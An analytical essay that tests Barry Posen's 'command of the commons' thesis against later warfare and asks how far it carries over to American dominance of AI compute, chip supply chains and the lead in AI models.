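# Barry Posen's "command of the commons" as an analogy for dominance of compute

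## What Posen argued in 2003

"Command of the commons" is a term in military strategy for one state's dominance of the sea, space and the air. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, popularized the term in a 2003 article on the military foundation of American power. Analysts of AI policy now make similar claims about American dominance of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Posen's claim was narrower than the phrase suggests, and the comparison with compute depends on the details of that claim.

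When Posen (2003) wrote *Command of the Commons*, the Soviet collapse had left the United States without an equal. Few people in the American foreign policy elite disputed that the country should use that position to shape the world, but they disagreed about how. Primacy, which Posen associated with the George W. Bush administration, meant preserving and expanding the American lead over all other states, by American force alone if necessary. Selective engagement meant working through allies, above all to keep peace among the great powers. Posen counted both as forms of hegemony and asked which of them American military power could sustain.

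### The definition of command

Posen used "the commons" to mean areas that belong to no one state and give access to much of the globe. The sea and space fit that description. Airspace legally belongs to the country underneath, but Posen included the air above 15,000 feet because few countries could keep American warplanes out of it.

Posen's definition of command has three parts. The United States must get vastly more military use out of the sea, space and air than others do. It must be able to credibly threaten to keep others out. It must also be able to defeat anyone who tries to keep it out, leaving them unable to try again for a very long time.

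American command of the commons does not stop other states from using them in peacetime. Other states sail, fly and launch satellites, and they may have military forces that can exploit the commons as long as the United States does not hinder them. Foreign armies can even navigate by American GPS satellites, though Washington can revoke their access. Command therefore mostly concerns what would happen in a war, and observers can measure it only indirectly in peacetime.

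Command also allows for early defeats. Posen likened it to what the historian Paul Kennedy called "naval mastery", in which a dominant navy may suffer small defeats far from home and soon reverse them. In space, for example, an enemy might cripple some American satellites with space mines or tiny interceptors, though these tricks would probably succeed only once. Posen expected that the United States would have a difficult period, then rebuild its satellites, destroy the enemy's space capability and try to enforce a permanent ban on its antisatellite weapons.

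Britain commanded the sea in the nineteenth century, but it could strike quickly only within range of its ships' guns, and any army it landed moved inland slowly. Railways, mines and torpedoes later reduced even that advantage. Posen argued that satellites and precision-guided bombs had partly reversed the trend, because they let the United States find and hit targets deep inside a continent.

### Where command comes from

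Posen starts with money. The United States produced 23 percent of gross world product, compared with 10 percent for China and 7 percent for Japan. Those figures adjust for differences in local prices, which raises China's share; at market exchange rates, the United States produced 29.5 percent and China 3.4 percent. The Pentagon budgeted nearly as much for military research and development in 2001 as Germany and France together budgeted for their entire armed forces.

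Most states do not try to control the commons because the weapons needed are so expensive. A nuclear attack submarine, the main tool for hunting other submarines in the open ocean, cost more than $1 billion, and the newest American type cost more than $2 billion. The US Navy had 54 in service. Only four other countries could build one, and China could barely do so. A Nimitz-class aircraft carrier cost $5 billion, and France was the only country besides the United States with a nuclear-powered carrier. In addition to money, a challenger would need the industry to design such weapons, the skill to make them work together, highly trained crews, and decades of experience.

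Bases and a command structure inherited from the Cold War let the United States use this equipment around the world. The country has military installations in about three dozen foreign countries and territories. When Turkey refused to let the United States use its territory for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces had enough other bases in the region to go ahead without it. The command structure divides the world among regional headquarters, each led by a four-star commander who plans wars, runs joint exercises and conducts military diplomacy in that region.

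Posen did not think command was permanent. Nobody could challenge it in the short term, and careful spending should keep the United States ahead in the medium term. But if another country came to rival the United States in economic and technological capacity, a challenge would be hard to prevent. He thought air was already the weakest of the three domains. Russian firms were selling advanced surface-to-air missiles to anyone who could pay, China had bought a significant number, and American methods of suppressing air defences did not seem to be keeping up.

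### The contested zone

Command stops as American forces approach an enemy's territory. On land, in the air below 15,000 feet, and at sea within several hundred kilometres of the shore, they enter what Posen called the contested zone, where weak opponents have a good chance of doing real damage. He gave five reasons:

1. Local forces usually have more at stake in the war than the United States does, and so will often suffer more to win it.
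2. They usually have more men of fighting age to spare, who still matter in cities, jungles and mountains.
3. They know the terrain and the weather, and because they are often defending, they can disperse, dig in and hide.
4. They have studied how Americans fight, some of them through Western training, and there are reports that they share what they learn.
5. Weapons for close combat cost far less than weapons for the commons, and the Cold War left a great many of them behind.

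The fifth reason is that the barrier to entry is low, because cheap weapons can threaten expensive warships. In the late 1980s a $1,500 Iranian floating mine of First World War design nearly sank the American frigate Samuel Roberts. The US Navy's Arleigh Burke destroyers cost about $1 billion each, enough to buy more than 650,000 such mines.

The ratio exaggerates what mines can do. They work in narrow or shallow water, where they can delay the stronger side, but they do not give their owner the use of the ocean. In 2003, British, American and Australian mine hunters took nearly a week to clear eleven mines from the channel to the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr. If missiles on the shore can also hit the mine hunters, the warships that come to protect them come under fire too, and Posen thought that clearing the mines might then be impossible.

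Cheap weapons have a similar effect in the air. Antiaircraft guns and short-range heat-seeking missiles accounted for 71 percent of the coalition's aircraft losses in the 1991 Gulf War. Pilots avoid them by flying higher, but then have more trouble telling a tank from a decoy. Over Kosovo in 1999, NATO aircraft did little damage to the Serbian army in the field. They could still destroy bridges and power stations, which cannot be hidden, and Posen argued that this threat to Serbia's economy forced its government to settle.

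Posen predicted that American forces would have trouble in the contested zone, but he said explicitly that he was not predicting their defeat. The evidence was thinner than the list of reasons suggests. The opponents of the 1990s had been good at fighting on land, in the air or near the shore, but none had been good at all three, and no great power had recently fought a first-class coastal navy. Posen was extrapolating from weak enemies to stronger ones. He named China and Iran, which he thought could plausibly master a range of such capabilities within a decade.

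### Why command does not support primacy

A policy of primacy aims to eliminate threats before they mature, if necessary by preventive war. It is hard to persuade other governments to support such wars, so the United States would have to be able to fight them alone, anywhere, including on the enemy's own ground. Bush's Pentagon hoped to gain that ability by extending its technological lead into the contested zone. Posen called this a chimera, because the enemy would still have its stake in the war, its numbers and its cheap weapons.

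Posen treated the quick American victory over the Iraqi army in 2003 as an exception to his argument, because Iraq had been an unusually easy opponent. A twelve-year arms embargo had kept it from repairing its air defences, and it let its best units be destroyed outside Baghdad instead of making a stand in the city. Nearly 160,000 troops were in the country afterwards, but a senior British official in the occupation agreed that this was too few to keep order.

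Posen also thought that primacy would weaken the command it relied on. If the United States tried to become able to attack anyone without allies, it would alarm other states. Some would withhold bases, and some might join forces against it, which would raise the cost of staying ahead.

Selective engagement requires things that command can deliver. An aggressor who invades a neighbour has to move heavy forces and supplies over long distances, exposed to American satellites and aircraft, so the United States can protect the neighbour very effectively. The United States can also wait, because its territory is largely safe from attack and control of the sea lets it cut an enemy off from trade and weapons. American and allied ships helped isolate Iraq in this way from 1990, and when war began in 2003, Iraq's conventional weapons had on the whole not improved since 1991.

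All of this requires allies, who provide the bases and have more of the forces needed in the contested zone. Britain and France together had nearly 50 percent more mine-hunting vessels than the US Navy. They also had 63 infantry battalions, compared with about 60 in the entire active US Army.

In return, allies get protection and a set of collective goods, which many countries share whether or not they pay for them. World trade, travel, telecommunications and commercial satellite imagery depend on order in the commons, which American forces maintain. Posen suggested, without testing the idea, that this may help explain why other powers had grudgingly accepted American hegemony. ACOUP's *Collections* (2026), a blog primer on military theory, still describes the US Navy as "a load-bearing component of the global economy".

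### How the thesis has fared

Posen later drew a more modest policy from the same military facts. In *Command of the Commons*, a chapter of the book *Restraint*, Posen (2014) no longer recommended selective engagement. He proposed that the United States give up hegemony and do much less abroad, but keep command of the commons as its military strategy.

Other scholars asked whether command would last, especially near China. Evan Montgomery warned in *Contested Primacy in the Western Pacific* that Chinese precision missiles were undermining American dominance in East Asia. Stephen Biddle and Ivan Oelrich then examined a case Posen had left to the very long term, a rival that is an economic equal. Their article "Future Warfare in the Western Pacific" credits Posen with the term "command of the commons". It looks ahead to about 2040 and assumes that neither side can outspend the other.

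Biddle and Oelrich's argument is more about physics than budgets. A missile launcher on land can hide among hills, trees and lorries, while a ship or an aircraft stands out against the sea or the sky, so better sensors favour whoever holds the shore. But to hit moving ships far away, the defender needs radar. A radar reveals its position when it transmits, needs a clear line of sight, and has to stay close enough to land for missiles there to protect it. Biddle and Oelrich calculated that, because the Earth curves, neither China nor the United States will easily keep the other out of the sea or air more than about 400 to 600 kilometres from a friendly coast.

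Biddle and Oelrich (2016), in *Can the United States Command the Commons in East Asia?*, concluded that American command there was "unsustainable" and that China could not replace it. Each side would control the area around its own or its allies' land, but neither could move freely in wartime across much of the South and East China Seas. By Posen's tests, the United States could still deny those waters to others but would lose the use of them itself. Most American allies would lie mostly or entirely beyond China's reach, though Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, would not. China could probably not sustain an invasion of the island, because Taiwan's own missiles would sink the supply ships, but it could stop the merchant shipping on which Taiwan's economy depends.

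A more recent study, Anderson and Press's *Access Denied?* (2025), reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the bases. It modelled a war over Taiwan in which Chinese missiles strike the airfields that American fighters fly from. In an interview for The International Security Podcast's *Airpower and the Sino-American Contest for Military Primacy in Asia* (2025), Nicholas Anderson said the United States would lose 300 to 400 or more aircraft in 30 days, most of them parked in the open. Spreading the aircraft over 15 or 24 bases instead of six did not solve the problem. With better missile defence and jamming, losses were still 200 to 300. Only concrete shelters showed real promise, because China would then need many missiles to destroy one aircraft, whereas a single missile could destroy several unsheltered ones.

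Anderson thought the United States would more likely withdraw after a few terrible days than keep taking such losses. The model also leaves out submarines, which were central to Posen's case for command of the sea. But it does weaken one of his sources of command, the overseas bases, because in this war they would be inside the contested zone, whereas in 2003 they were staging points for reaching it.

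Iran tested Posen's argument about coastal waters in 2026, when it closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for the Persian Gulf's oil, after American strikes began on 28 February. It used fast attack craft, shore-based missiles, mines and drones, according to Mann's *Contesting the Littoral Terrain*. All but the drones are on Posen's 2003 list of weapons for denying coastal waters. American ships shot down nearly everything Iran fired at them, but the strait was still closed three months later, according to Jackson's *The Price of Doubt* (2026). The American effort drew ships from every other region and used an estimated 1,000 Tomahawk missiles, more than three years' production according to Brookings' *A sinking feeling* (2026). The price gap between American weapons and those used against them had also extended to drones. In the Red Sea, where the Houthi militia had attacked shipping since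 2023, the United States sometimes fired $2 million missiles at $20,000 drones.

Posen's concept of the contested zone predicted well where American forces would struggle, and against whom. The United States also kept its power to deny others the use of the sea, and imposed its own blockade on 13 April (*The death of free seas*, Washington Examiner). Posen's account of collective goods held up less well. He had tied them to order in the commons, but a tanker from the Gulf has to pass through the contested zone before it reaches the open ocean. Kardon (2026) builds on this point in *How America Lost Command of the Commons*, arguing that the United States still commands "the strategic heights and depths", meaning the air, space and the deep sea, but that without control of the straits and coastal waters it can no longer reliably protect the trading system that others valued it for.

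## How the idea is carried over to compute, and where the concepts differ

In June 2026, The Economist's *AI has granted America vast new power* (2026) argued that the American government had become the gatekeeper to the most capable AI models and most of the world's compute. It said commentators were badly wrong to treat a peace deal with Iran as proof of American decline.

This resembles a claim to command, but no author seems to have applied Posen's phrase to compute. The nearest extension compares American and Chinese forces and adds land and cyberspace to Posen's three domains. Other writers make similar claims in their own terms. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that the AI race is about infrastructure more than models, and that the United States is far ahead. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that whichever nation leads in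 deploying compute worldwide will have leverage over the rules for using it. Anyone making the full analogy therefore has to combine Posen's argument with claims that others made for different purposes.

### "Command of Commerce" and the case for restraint

*Command of Commerce*, a 2025 book by Ben Vagle and Stephen Brooks, has the title closest to Posen's phrase. The similarity may well be deliberate, since Posen's article cites an earlier essay on American primacy that Brooks co-wrote. But neither author credits Posen in *How Undergraduate Research Reframed the U.S.–China Power Balance*, a Dartmouth interview about the book. The book also covers the whole economy, with chips as one case.

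Vagle and Brooks think GDP is misleading because it records where production happens, and control of production matters more. *Steve Brooks and Ben Vagle on U.S.-China Economic Competition* (Gluck, Vagle and colleagues, 2025) explains the alternative measure, which adds up the profits of the world's 2,000 largest companies by home country. American firms earn about 38 percent of global profits and Chinese firms about 16 percent. In high technology the American share is 56 percent and the Chinese share 6 percent. The United States and its allies together earn 84 percent of high-tech profits, according to a note on Vagle and Brooks's book by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo.

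In Brooks's example, Apple kept $600 of the price of a $1,000 iPhone as profit. Chinese firms supplied about $16 of the $400 in parts, and China earned $6 for assembling them, although the whole $400 appears in trade statistics as a Chinese export.

Brooks told Wei (2026), in *China Isn't 12 Feet Tall*, that profits are the best measure of economic leverage because they reflect how hard a firm is to replace. But profits don't capture all leverage. Brooks grants that China's hold on raw materials such as rare earths gives it real leverage for now, even though it earns very little of the world's high-tech profit. He thinks stockpiles would solve this, because metals keep for decades. China cannot stockpile chips in the same way, because they are out of date within a few years.

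The book then models what would happen if China invaded Taiwan and the United States responded with sanctions or a broad economic cutoff. Across six scenarios, China's short-term losses are 5 to 11 times those of the United States if American allies join in. The initial disruption would affect 3.5 to 4 percent of US GDP. This 5-to-11-fold gap depends on allies. If the United States acted alone, its losses would be about 70 percent of China's, which would make the cutoff a weak threat. RSIS's *Command of Commerce* (2025), a summary of a seminar Brooks gave in Singapore, notes that East Asian countries would suffer more than the United States. That would give the allies closest to China the most reason to hesitate.

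Brooks also urged the US Navy to prioritize planning a blockade, so command of commerce partly relies on command of the sea. He and Vagle would save the cutoff for a war, because China can be cut off only once. They make an exception for semiconductors, the sector that produces compute, which they would restrict in peacetime because chips matter so much for weapons.

In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen also apply grand strategy to compute. They argue for restraint, the strategy that Posen adopted in 2014, but mention neither him nor the commons. They think a rival's progress in AI matters only if it threatens the security of the American homeland, and they expect several centres of AI power, as with nuclear weapons. In their view, the United States should invest at home and form looser partnerships with the countries, firms and wealth funds that can supply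 what it lacks.

Under Posen's version of restraint, the United States keeps command of the commons and the power to shut others out. Lonergan and Jensen would rely less on shutting others out. They see China's recent export controls on critical minerals, since withdrawn, as a warning about using trade restrictions to hold China back. China controls 98 percent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, and processes 90 percent of rare earths.

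### The analogy element by element

The barriers to entry Posen described were the cost of submarines and carriers and the decades of experience behind them. Compute has comparable barriers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years. Chip performance per dollar improved much more slowly, so developers kept up that pace by spending more. The supply chain is also very concentrated. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* puts the American chip designer Nvidia at an estimated 88 percent of the market for AI processors, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC at more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML makes all the machines that print leading-edge circuits.

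oiip's *The Great AI Game*, from an Austrian institute, concludes that no state besides the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer of AI, however much it spends. That barrier keeps out more countries than the cost of nuclear submarines did in 2003, but it does less to keep out China, the rival that American strategists worry about most.

Denial carries over more easily. The US government can forbid the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment, as it has done with China since 2022, and a cloud company can close a customer's account. But Posen's threat of denial is mainly for wartime, while the United States restricts compute in peacetime, so it loses some of the surprise and gives its rival time to adapt.

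The counterpart of overseas bases would be the allies that make chips or host data centres. A student thesis by Zanella has a section on hyperscale data centres as "the new coaling stations", after the ports where steam navies refuelled. Such a network has some official backing. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) noted that OpenAI described its programme for building AI infrastructure abroad as coordinated with the US government. But the network is patchy. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found no major publicly known concentrations of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

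Allies in the chip supply chain also have more bargaining power than allies that host airfields. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without using Turkey's bases, but it has no other supplier if the Netherlands withholds ASML's machines.

The analogy fits best with Posen's claim that command lets the United States make fuller use of its other strengths. Compute can likewise contribute to intelligence, weapons, research and ordinary business. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude model to support its operations in Iran. Fortune reports that Anthropic staff are also working at the National Security Agency to make the company's Mythos model usable for cyberattacks.

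One paper, *AI Sovereignty* (2026), does propose assessing a country's AI power much as analysts assess combat airpower. It would measure the raw computing power available, the ability to keep up with each new generation of models, the range of models across the last three generations, and accumulated experience. These measures are notional, and the paper does not rank countries. It also points out that data centres become military targets once states depend on them.

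### Who owns the commons

Nobody made the sea, and ships only pass through it. Compute comes out of factories, and each chip has an owner. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make it possible to govern:

- **Detectability.** An AI supercomputer contains tens of thousands of chips and can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, though an owner might hide one underground or inside another industrial site.
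- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it.
- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed and memory.
- **Supply chain concentration.** A few firms dominate the key steps of production.

Data and algorithms are much harder to control than compute, because anyone with a copy can make another. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium, which is a better analogy than the sea for how a state would control it. The state would not need a fleet, because it would track the chips and license their buyers.

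These properties also make compute the opposite of a commons in the economist's sense, a shared resource from which it is hard to exclude people. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of collective ownership in AI, finds that the gap between the promise of a commons and the reality of concentration is widest at the compute layer. The mismatch with Posen's term is partly a matter of vocabulary, since he uses "commons" to mean areas that give access to other places. But the analogy is also limited by an economic difference, because a foreign company using a chip prevents anyone else from using it at the same time, while a foreign freighter crossing the Pacific doesn't prevent an American one from crossing.

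Posen thought that open sea lanes and other collective goods might help reconcile other countries to American power. The United States can offer its allies compute as well, but it gives up more by doing so in a shortage, because American companies are competing for the same chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reported in May that chip production had become a binding constraint on new data centres and that rising prices might shut out scientists.

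The analogy also has a problem with ownership, because the US Navy belongs to the state and follows its orders, while the data centres belong to companies with their own customers and views. *Digital Disintegration* (2025), an essay in the journal *International Organization*, argues that the leading AI firms hold authority outside state control and that governments are splitting up the digital order as they try to confront that authority. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. CFR's account of the dispute concludes that nobody has settled whether firms or the state should govern AI. American companies can therefore dominate compute without the American government having command of it.

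Posen's text partly answers the ownership objection. He counts high airspace as part of the commons even though it has legal owners, so ownership does not settle whether something is a commons if the owner cannot enforce it.

GPS is a closer parallel. The American military built it and still controls how well foreigners can use it. Until 2000, the government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. President Clinton ended this because accurate positioning was commercially valuable, and because officials believed they could jam the signal in one region without disrupting it elsewhere. A cloud service that sells computing time abroad and can suspend a customer works in much the same way.

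The reply shows that a built and owned system can be part of command, but not that such a system is a commons. In Posen's argument, space is the commons, and GPS is equipment that helps the United States exploit it. Compute looks more like the equipment. It also differs from GPS because each extra user of a data centre leaves less capacity for the others, while an extra GPS receiver takes nothing from other receivers.

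The history of GPS suggests that such control may not last. Posen thought a comparable system would be hard to build, but noted that the European Union planned to build one with 30 satellites for an estimated 3 billion euros. The project's supporters argued that Europe would lose its "autonomy in defense" without it. Europe's system, Galileo, and China's BeiDou are both in service today.

### Power over hubs

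The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have an explanation of American power that fits an owned and built system better, and it does not involve armed force. In their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman studied the internet and SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Companies build networks to save money, and newcomers tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections. A few hubs end up handling most of the traffic.
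2. Leaving a hub is costly unless many others leave as well, so the pattern tends to last.
3. Most hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States, whose governments have legal authority over them.
4. A government with suitable laws and agencies can make a hub hand over information, which is the panopticon effect, or make it shut someone out, which is the chokepoint effect.

The fourth step can fail. The United States and its allies could monitor banks through SWIFT and also cut them off from it. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' help, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that another country be excluded.

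The TRENDS study applies this account to compute and finds both effects in the positions of Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the three big American cloud companies. The evidence for the panopticon effect is weaker than the study suggests. CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) warns that Washington lacks proper oversight of what customers do on American clouds, which may be supplying China with compute it is short of. If so, the United States can stop a shipment of chips more easily than it can see what a remote customer is running, which is the reverse of its position on the internet.

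Farrell and Newman built on the work of Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy who wrote about "structural power", the power to shape the framework within which others have to act. On this view, the United States could gain influence through compute without cutting anyone off. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that the organizations that command compute also command the agenda of what people build and evaluate. This influence is hard to measure because there may be no dispute in which to observe it.

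Posen's theory and Farrell and Newman's lead to different expectations about compute. Under Posen's, an analyst should ask how much more use the United States gets from a domain than others do, whereas under Farrell and Newman's, the size of the lead matters less than whether anyone can bypass the hub. The Netherlands has little compute, but it has a say in who can make advanced chips because ASML is based there. A country with most of the world's data centres might have no such power if customers could easily rent computing power elsewhere.

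The two theories also point to different dangers. Farrell and Newman's theory leads us to ask whether Washington has the legal authority it needs and whether The Hague and Taipei will cooperate, while Posen's leads us to ask whether anyone can protect the factories and the shipping. Both dangers matter for TSMC, because legal authority over a Taiwanese factory is of little use if China stops the ships that serve it.

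The largest difference is in how other states can respond after the United States uses its power. In Posen's definition, a state that loses a contest for the commons cannot try again for a very long time, because its fleet or satellites are gone. A state that loses access to a hub still has its engineers and money, and now has a strong reason to build a replacement. Other states that fear the same treatment have a reason to help it or to build their own.

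Companies normally stay with a hub because leaving alone would put them at a disadvantage, and overuse also weakens this protection. Vagle makes this point about foreign manufacturers in China, which find it hard to leave one by one but would leave quickly if a war forced them all out together. An export ban on chips similarly pushes every Chinese AI company towards domestic suppliers at once, giving those suppliers customers they could not have won on their own.

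How fast this happens depends on how hard the replacement is to build. A new messaging service mainly needs banks that agree to use it, while a new chip industry also needs machines that only one company can make. American control of compute should therefore erode more slowly than the theory's financial cases suggest. Some countries may not try to match it. *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggests that smaller, "good enough" models under a country's own control may outlast better ones that come with conditions.

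So far there are few alternatives. France's defence ministry has hired the French company Mistral to build a military AI system and keep its intelligence on French servers, and South Korea has its own large language model, HyperCLOVA X, according to Just Security. Canada committed $2 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure, but American cloud companies still operate key facilities there under American law.

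## How large the American lead in compute is, and what it buys

Posen's first test is whether a state gets vastly more use out of a domain than others do. By most estimates, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. Estimates for China range from 5 to 15 percent, mainly because researchers count different things.

### Counting machines, chips and users

The best-known figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, in which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) put the American share of AI supercomputer performance at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. They searched public sources for AI supercomputers, which they defined as single sites with at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest system of the time, and added up the advertised speed of the chips in each. Their list of about 500 machines covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity,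 but they think the national shares are broadly representative. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who also used public data on AI clusters, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

Later reports often rely on figures from the same period, so their agreement adds little evidence. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, still cited the 75 and 15 percent figures in August 2026. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) dates its own figure of almost three-quarters to May 2025.

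Newer evidence comes from customs records, which can show where advanced AI chips go because nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging. Epoch AI, a research institute that helped compile the 2025 list, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many of them were weaker models.

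These figures all count compute by location, but a customer can rent a machine in another country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) instead counts compute by owner, using chipmakers' sales, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 3 percent of the world total, and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

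ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds both back in. It estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, a leading Nvidia chip from 2023, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The world total is about 20 million, so China's share would be 14 percent, with a range of 9 to 24 percent.

The American lead over China is between five to one and fourteen to one, depending on the method. Access is the most relevant measure for Posen's test of use, because a rented chip computes as well as an owned one. Ownership matters more for denial, since the owner can end the rental. None of these estimates measures American legal control, which extends beyond the country's own soil and companies. Washington even maintains that Huawei's AI chips contain American technology and therefore violate its export controls.

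### The cost of entry

The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or 2 percent of US GDP, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At the price in Posen's article, that would buy 134 aircraft carriers. The world will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. Goujon and colleagues report that American AI companies outspent Chinese ones on this infrastructure by five to one in 2022 and 2023, and by ten to one in 2025. Europe is further behind. Its major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon and Anthropic's single cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana.

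Competing at the frontier is also becoming more expensive. Pilz and colleagues project that, if the trends up to early 2025 continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will cost $200 billion, use two million chips, and need as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce.

However, money alone is no longer enough to get chips. Their production has replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new compute, and TSMC's chief executive said in late 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce, according to CNAS. Customers have booked TSMC's most advanced production lines through 2028, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. Memory is also scarce. More than 20 significant companies made it in the 1990s, but repeated gluts bankrupted most of them, and only three main producers remain. These producers are wary of overbuilding. Both they and TSMC invested less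 in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though spending on AI was surging.

This shortage makes it hard for a newcomer to catch up, but it limits the United States too. Two of the three memory producers are South Korean, and TSMC and ASML are also foreign. American companies use most of the output of a supply chain that their government only partly controls. China may be in a weaker position. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the American one.

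The location of the machines could also change. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that speed matters most. A one-year delay costs an American project about $550 million over its lifetime, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The United States ranks second in their model, behind the United Arab Emirates, but one more year of delay would drop it to fifth. The model rests on many contestable assumptions, and its main ranking leaves out the war in the Gulf. Still, it points to a weakness that the navy Posen described did not have, because companies could build their next data centre in another country.

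### Where China is stronger

Chips and data centres are the parts of the AI industry where the United States and its partners do best. Goujon and colleagues compared eight layers of the industry, from raw materials to finished applications, and converted market shares into scores from 0 to 4. The partners are the other G7 countries, the rest of the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and a few others.

| Layer | United States | Partners | China |
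|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On its own, the United States scores barely higher than China in semiconductors, and its partners account for most of the advantage. China's narrow lead in models reflects how widely people use them as well as how good they are.

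Electricity is China's most obvious advantage for compute. By 2030 China should have enough available power for 280 gigawatts of data centres running American hardware, more than double the American figure. Much of this would come from coal plants that now run less than half the time. But Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, so 280 gigawatts of data centres with Chinese chips would provide only as much compute as about 110 gigawatts with American ones. Goujon and colleagues think even that would be enough to match American compute, if China had the chips.

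China does not yet have enough chips to match the largest American data centres. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and cost an estimated $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Spare electricity cannot make up for missing chips, so the chip supply limits how much computing power China can have.

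The same logic works against the United States in raw materials. China produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium, which goes into the cores of fibre-optic cables. AI data centres need far more of this cable than ordinary ones, and the world produces very little germanium, so a cut in supply could delay American construction.

### What the lead buys in model quality

Every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Goujon and colleagues, who use an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed by 3 to 14 months. In November 2026, the writer Dan Wang put the gap at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came third in a summer ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI.

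This is a small gap for such a large difference in compute. Part of the explanation is that algorithms keep improving. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute to get the same result. That rate is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. A rival with a fifth of the leader's compute can match today's best model once the requirement has fallen to a fifth of its present level:

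(1/3)^t = 1/5, so t = ln 5 / ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years

The rival is therefore about 18 months behind. With a ninth of the leader's compute, it would be two years behind. If the requirement halved only once a year, the rival with a fifth of the compute would be about 28 months behind.

The calculation overstates the rival's wait because it holds the rival's compute fixed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the rival's compute grew at that pace, the two effects together would multiply what it could do by 7.5 each year, and the wait would fall to ln 5 / ln 7.5 years, or about ten months. That is within the observed range, though the match may be partly luck. Chinese developers also shorten the gap by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

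The rival does not necessarily catch up, though. The leader has access to better algorithms too and buys more chips, so it will have moved ahead by the time the rival reaches today's frontier. If both sides improve at the same rate, the rival stays ten months behind.

Chinese developers say the shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the gaps with the United States in talent, models and applications all come from the shortage of compute. A lab with few chips can run few experiments, so its researchers learn less, and the best of them leave for labs that have more chips.

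A lead of months can matter a great deal in cybersecurity. Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit unknown software flaws at scale, and Chinese defenders cannot fix the flaws it finds until they have a comparable model. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, called this "one-way transparency". Goujon and colleagues expected China to have a model of that level within months, so the United States would need to keep producing new advantages of this kind as the old ones expired.

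### What it buys in quantity

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the American lead of a few months in models matters less than the lead in compute. China could erase the lead in models by stealing a model's parameters or by distillation, but it would still lack the machines to run as many copies. Parrack puts the American compute advantage at nine to one, so if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

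The gap could be wider in practice. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each uses half a unit for research, China has half a unit left for everything else and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much.

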